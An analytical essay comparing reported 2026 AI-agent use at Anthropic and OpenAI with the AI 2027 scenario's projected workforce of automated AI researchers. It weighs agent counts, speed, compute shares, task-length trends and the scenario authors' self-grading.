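Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has treated the acceleration of AI progress as real since at least September, when he argued that AI was increasingly building its successors and urged the industry to slow down. Anthropic had supported the same view in June, reporting that the length of tasks models can complete, measured by the time a person would need, was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven earlier.

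However, the three examples in Anthropic's post don't show task length growing faster over the last two years. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours a year after that. That is more than 20-fold growth in the first year and eightfold in the second. Three models from one company are a poor sample, and Opus 3 may have been unusually weak at such tasks. But the examples suggest that much of the improvement came before agents were doing a large part of the company's work.

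Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Progress can thus speed up because people discover a better method. METR's comparison partly allows for this, because its earlier period starts in March 2024. But METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary later pace look like an acceleration.

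The estimate depends as much on which models are included as on which dates are chosen. METR's factor of 1.9 falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, and other choices in the analysis give values between 1.1 and 2.9. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure. Earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's models, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If Anthropic's older models were better than their scores, part of the apparent acceleration comes from its scores catching up with its models' actual ability.

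A similar disagreement arose over Mythos Preview in the spring. On Anthropic's version of the index, the model represented about six months of progress in two months. Converted to Epoch AI's scale, which allows comparison with OpenAI's and Google's models, its score was roughly on trend. Todd thought chance or an unusually large training run explained the jump better than faster research did, because AI hadn't yet made researchers productive enough to account for it. METR's later finding on training compute counts against the training-run explanation for the year as a whole, and three further models make chance less likely too.

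The technology writer Ramez Naam objects to using benchmarks at all. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents handling much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest, because real work is messier. He found that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time in actual use grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's benchmark results would predict, so the gap between the two was widening.

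Naam's argument is strongest against people who assume a benchmark result shows what agents can do at work. Four months is a short period, though, and employees may give agents harder or vaguer tasks as they trust them more, which would hold the measured length down. Naam also relies on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not released comparable data, so he can't show that the pace at Anthropic is unchanged.

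METR limited its claim to well-specified tasks and acknowledged that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the real improvement. METR and Naam could both be right, since Anthropic's models may be improving twice as fast on problems with a clear answer while their usefulness in open-ended research grows more slowly. That slower growth would limit how much each new model helps to build the next one, because people would still take about as long as before to choose experiments and judge unclear results.

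## How the observations compare with scenarios of large AI workforces

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known workforce of this kind. In its scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each of its AI models to help build the next. The scenario gives dates and figures for the number of model copies, their speed and their effect on research, which readers can compare with what real companies report.

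### What the scenarios project

Kokotajlo and colleagues express the effect on research as a multiplier on algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for training and running models. With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes twelve months of this progress in eight. They attribute about half of past AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, so the overall pace is roughly ½ × multiplier + ½. The last column of the table uses this formula. The table's figure for the end of 2026 comes from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), a later assessment by the group behind the scenario.

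| Date in the scenario | Algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help | Implied overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 times | 1.25 times |
| End of 2026 | 1.9 times | 1.45 times |
| January 2027 | 3 times | 2 times |
| March 2027 | 4 times | 2.5 times (the authors say roughly 2) |
| August 2027 | 25 times | 13 times |
| September 2027 | 50 times | 25.5 times |

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 in March 2027. The scenario equates them with 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times normal speed, which is four Agent-3 copies per coder. However, a footnote gives the equivalent of about eight copies per superhuman coder, which would make 25,000 superhuman coders. The two figures are consistent only if each group of eight copies is worth two of these sped-up coders.

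The company keeps its human engineers because Agent-3 is still weak at research taste, the ability to choose what to study and which experiments to run. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 run at about 50 times human speed, and each is better at AI research than any person.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by 2027. He expected companies to run very large numbers of automated researchers and fit years of algorithmic progress into a much shorter time. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* graded eight of his major predictions in mid-2026 and found three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade, which has little to do with the size of an AI workforce.

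Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that this description requires a high level of skill and includes many copies running at high speed, and infers that such a system could do all or nearly all AI research and development without human help. Kokotajlo and colleagues use Amodei's phrase for June 2027, three months after the 200,000 copies first appear, so even in their scenario a large workforce of superhuman coders comes before the country of geniuses.

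### How the number of copies is calculated

The number of copies comes from a short formula:

copies = total computing power × share used to run research agents ÷ computing power per copy

In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that was standard in 2024. He projects that the leading company will have 7 million H100 equivalents in the first quarter of 2027 and use 6% of them, or about 420,000, to run research agents. He calculates that these could run 300,000 copies of the agents, or one for every 1.4 H100 equivalents.

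The computing power each copy needs depends on how fast it runs. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. If many copies share a chip, one reading serves all of them, but each copy produces tokens more slowly. Dean calculates that 1,000 of the specialised chips he expects in 2027 could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. The slower arrangement produces about 15 times as many tokens in total.

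This trade-off explains why Dean's table has 300,000 copies in early 2027 while the scenario has 200,000. Dean equates 500 words per second with 50 times human thinking speed, which implies that a person thinks at 10 words per second. At 0.75 words per token, his copies run at about 17 times human speed. Multiplying copies by speed shows that the two workforces are about the same size, equivalent to 5.2 million copies at human speed in Dean's table and 6 million in the scenario.

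The 6% share is a much weaker part of the calculation. Dean calls his section on how companies divide their computing power a best guess, "not an informed forecast". He puts the share at 4% in 2026 and holds it at 6% throughout 2027, because running more agents would leave too little computing power for the experiments they design. He raises the share for experiments from 6% in 2026 to 35% in late 2027.

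### Comparing the two workforces

The table sets the scenario's workforce of March 2027 beside the published evidence from 2026.

| | *AI 2027*, March 2027 | Observed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 200,000 | About 30,000 at once on Anthropic's main platform |
| Speed | 30 times human thinking speed | No published figure |
| Skill | Better than the best human coder, but weaker at research taste | Strong on clearly specified tasks, weak on an open-ended research question |
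| Autonomy | AI does all the coding, and people manage teams of agents | Over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed a person to step in |
| Share of computing power | 6% | Not published |
| Effect on research | Algorithmic progress 4 times as fast, overall progress roughly 2 times | Anthropic's overall pace about 1.9 times the earlier rate, or about 1.7 times from AI alone |

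Anthropic's 30,000 agents are 15% as many as the scenario's 200,000 copies. But the scenario's copies run at 30 times human speed, so they do as much thinking as 6 million copies at human speed. If Anthropic's agents worked at human speed, they would do 0.5% as much thinking as the scenario's copies.

The real figure may be even lower. Anthropic estimated how long its staff would need to read everything their agents write, which implies that the agents write about 6.4 million words a week for each person in engineering and research. At 6 to 19 agent-hours per human hour, each person's agents ran for 240 to 760 hours a week, so an agent averaged 2.3 to 7.4 words per second. Agents write much faster than that while generating text, but they spend much of their running time waiting for people and tools. At these average rates, 30,000 agents would write 70,000 to 220,000 words per second, or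 0.1% to 0.4% of the 60 million that the scenario's workforce produces.

This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different months and assumes that all 30,000 agents write at the average rate. Counting words also does not measure their quality. But Dean calculates the number of copies from how much the chips can produce, so his copies are always busy, whereas a count of running agents may include many that are waiting.

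The number of agents could match the scenario long before their output does. Growing from 30,000 to 200,000 agents takes about 2.7 doublings, so if the count doubled every two months after August 2026, it would pass 200,000 in late January or February 2027, slightly ahead of the scenario. Anthropic could reach that number partly by letting staff leave more sessions open, which would add almost nothing to its research.

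The observations are much closer to the scenario on AI's effect on research. If AI alone has made Anthropic's overall pace 1.7 times as fast, the scenario's half-and-half formula implies algorithmic progress is 2.4 times as fast. This exceeds the scenario's figure of 1.9 for the end of 2026, even though the agents produce less than a hundredth as much text as the scenario's workforce of March 2027.

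One explanation is that METR's estimate, on which the 1.7 rests, is too high for this purpose because it measures progress on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of only 1.3 times the earlier rate. If AI caused 80% of that smaller increase, algorithmic progress would be about 1.5 times as fast, which is behind the scenario. Another explanation is that the first agents contribute the most to the speedup. In the scenario, an enormous workforce of coders speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold, so a much smaller one could plausibly provide a good part of that gain.

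### How the authors grade their own scenario

In February 2026, AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. For each measure, it calculated the pace of actual progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. The combined figure was about 65%, and ranged from 58% to 66% depending on how the categories were averaged.

| Measure | Scenario | Reality |
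|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth in the length of coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Pace of 1 | Pace of 1.04 |

The last row depends on which version of the forecast is graded. The graph that the authors originally shared contained an error, and measured against that graph, the pace was only 0.66. The 65% also depends on the weighting. Across the 15 individual predictions, rather than the categories, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. The authors preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result.

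The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up research on AI software. A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently one of the graders, explained that this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of the starting level. In a hypothetical example, they first estimate a speedup of 1.3 times and predict 1.5 a year later, a rise of 0.2. They later decide that it started at 1.1 and reached 1.33. That is a rise of 0.23, faster than predicted, but measured from the original 1.3 it is only 0.03, or 15% of the predicted rise. A low score therefore means that AI helps less than the authors had thought, even if its usefulness is growing as fast as they predicted.

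In August 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. Part of the increase from 65% may come from a change in method, because the group dropped older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where SWE-bench had been one of the clearest shortfalls. The project also acknowledged that its section on mid-2026 looked more like a miss, since China had not merged its AI projects as predicted.

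None of the measures described in these gradings covers the number of copies or their speed. The gradings instead use the overall pace to adjust the date of an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

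The same adjustment applies to the workforce of 200,000, which the scenario reaches 23 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would take about 31 months, until around November 2027. At 90% the date would be about May 2027, and at 70% about January 2028. These dates assume that everything in the scenario moves at the same pace. The forecasts are also conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so pauses like OpenAI's in the summer of 2026 could delay the result without counting against the forecasts.

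As of 24 November, AI Futures Project had not published a newer grading. Some later figures suggest a faster pace. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion already works out to about $68 billion a year. METR's November estimate also raises the possibility that research is speeding up faster than the authors believed in August, when Kokotajlo thought AI had made programmers at leading companies only about twice as fast at coding.

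### The argument that very large workforces are near

The argument from current trends has four premises:

1. Agents already run for more hours than people work at leading AI companies, and those hours are growing fast.
2. The companies can keep finding enough computing power for them.
3. Agents are learning to complete longer tasks without help.
4. Once agents need less direction, human attention will no longer limit how many are useful.

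If all four hold, a company could soon use hundreds of thousands of agents.

The published ratios support the claim about hours, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI's research organisation. But agent-hours can't keep growing at the recent rate for long unless each one uses much less computing power. Dean expects the leading company's total computing power to grow 3.4-fold a year. If agent-hours doubled every two months, they would grow 64-fold in a year. With the same computing power per hour, agents' share of the total would have to rise almost 19-fold, for example from 5% to about 94%.

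Falling token costs could allow more growth in agent use. The forecasts behind *AI 2027* relied on an estimate that the cost of tokens falls about 50-fold a year. According to *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, the fall will be about tenfold, which would add many months to the time until superhuman coders arrive. With 3.4 times as much computing power, a 50-fold fall would allow 170 times as many agent-hours after a year, more than enough for the 64-fold growth. A tenfold fall would allow only 34 times as many, so the share of computing power going to agents would still have to almost double. Such estimates usually track the cost of a fixed level of ability. But companies tend to give their researchers the newest models, which may cost as much to run as the previous ones, so the saving on internal agents is probably smaller.

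Anthropic projects that if the current trend toward longer tasks holds, in 2027 AI systems could complete work that takes a person weeks. It acknowledges that the trend could follow an S-curve and flatten, but says it has not yet seen any sign of this.

A reader of Todd's article raised a different objection, that a junior developer who can build a major feature in a few weeks is not automatically ready to guide a large software project for years. Some people expect an AI that can complete tasks lasting several weeks to soon manage tasks lasting months, because both need planning and the ability to correct mistakes. The reader's example is a good reason not to treat a month-long project as a longer version of a week-long task, though it doesn't show that AI will stop improving at either.

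The claim about human attention is the weakest of the four. Anthropic argues that AI could keep accelerating the company's work even if Claude never developed good research taste. People would spend most of their time setting direction, which Anthropic describes as a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude would do the rest. In one possible future Anthropic describes, a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or 100,000.

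Amdahl's law makes gains that large difficult to reach while people still set the direction. If setting the direction takes 5% of the original work and AI does everything else instantly, each person can produce at most 20 times as much. A hundredfold gain requires cutting the human part to 1%, and a thousandfold gain requires cutting it to 0.1%. Companies could get around this limit by making each decision cover more work, but then a bad decision would waste more work.

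Coordination between agents is another obstacle. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* names communication between agents as its leading candidate for an unforeseen difficulty. After a person chooses the project, the agents still have to decide which parts matter and keep each other informed, which becomes harder as more of them work on the same code.

Better autonomy would get more work out of the existing agents. An agent that waits for a person during 80% of an interactive session would be about five times as productive without the waits. But on the estimate above, even five times the output of Anthropic's 30,000 agents would be less than 2% of what the scenario's workforce produces. The argument is a good reason to expect a large increase in the number of agents, but a workforce equal to 50,000 of the world's best coders would also need agents that are much faster and more skilled.

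### The argument that the number of copies isn't what decides

A sceptic can draw the opposite conclusion from the same companies:

1. They have the best models and every incentive to use them for research.
2. They already run tens of thousands of agents.
3. They have not measured a doubling of AI progress because of it.

So the number of copies, the sceptic concludes, is not what decides how fast AI improves.

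The companies have strong incentives to use their own agents, but they also have reasons to limit that use. They need chips for customers and training runs, and OpenAI restricted its own research twice in the summer of 2026 for safety reasons. Their use of agents that year therefore doesn't show the most that agents could have contributed.

The claim about doubling has become harder to defend since November, when Anthropic announced that it had met its twofold threshold, although it based this on its expectations for future models. The best estimate of AI's contribution so far is a factor of about 1.7, but the uncertainty range includes a doubling. OpenAI has not published an estimate of its overall pace.

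Research also takes time to show up in a model. A better training method that agents helped develop in August might not affect a finished model until months later. The newest models in METR's assessment completed training between July and October, so much of the research behind them was done when there were far fewer agents. If large numbers of agents make a difference, it should be easier to see in the models of 2027.

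The scenario does not predict that the overall pace of progress will double by the end of 2026 either. Its multiplier for that date is 1.9 for algorithms alone, or about 1.45 overall, so the lack of a measured doubling is not evidence against it. Todd made a similar point about the spring, when he estimated that AI was making progress only about 1.2 times as fast. In the default version of the AI Futures Project's model, AI research takes off about two years after the speedup reaches that level.

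The sceptic's conclusion is nevertheless largely right, and the scenario itself supports it. Dean projects that the number of copies will double during 2027, from 300,000 in the first quarter to 600,000 in the fourth. The copies also become 1.9 times as fast, so together they do about 3.7 times as much thinking. Over the same period, the multiplier on progress rises 500-fold, from 4 to 2,000, so the size of the workforce can't be the main cause.

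### Whether skill is the missing factor

Defenders of the scenario can reply that its large speedups require a level of skill that AI has not reached. A companion forecast, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders AI 2027*, defines the first such level, the superhuman coder. A company has one when 5% of its computing power can run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, and each agent completes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Together, the agents would match the coding output of 900 of its best engineers for every research engineer it employs. The definition covers carrying out experiments but not coming up with ideas or deciding which to pursue.

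The scenario's largest gains come after this level, when AI also becomes better than people at research. Between March and September 2027, the number of AI copies multiplied by their speed rises 2.5-fold. Based on Dean's figures, computing power for experiments grows about 3.4-fold over roughly the same months. If research output grew in proportion to these inputs, it would rise no more than 3.4-fold, but the scenario's multiplier rises 12.5-fold, from 4 to 50. The remaining factor of almost four has to come mainly from more skilled AI researchers, who waste fewer experiments and have better ideas.

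The evidence on how close current models are to that skill is mixed. In the Princeton-led test on unpublished papers, agents did the engineering well but gave up on good ideas too early, which suggests weak research taste. However, AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste. Those tasks had answers the testers could verify, and agents have generally done best on such tasks. The results may not show whether a model can choose a promising research direction when nobody will know the answer for months.

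If the scenario's defenders can blame any disappointing result on agents not being skilled enough yet, no result could count against the scenario. To avoid this, they need to specify how fast skill should improve and what they expect to see along the way.

The August update comes close to doing so. It assumes that the gain in coding speed from AI, after subtracting 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI currently makes coding 2 times as fast, that the gain doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to about 20 times. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months:

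| Date | Gain | Coding speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 1 | 2 times |
| January 2027 | 2 | 3 times |
| June 2027 | 4 | 5 times |
| November 2027 | 8 | 9 times |
| May 2028 | 19 | 20 times |

The estimate of current speed is uncertain. Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound, 1.04 times, comes from METR's trials, and starting from that value would delay the automated coder's projected arrival by almost two years, to around spring 2030. The five-month doubling time also relies partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff and on other researchers' impressions. The authors admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose these values, so the agreement between their forecasting methods is less reassuring.

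A company could test whether its agents' skill or their number matters more by giving some research teams a newer model, with the same limit on agents and computing power, and giving others more agents running the old model. Managers who didn't know which teams had the newer model could judge the research findings several months later. If the newer model helped much more than the additional agents, the number of running agents would be a poor guide to how close the company was to the scenario. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such a comparison.
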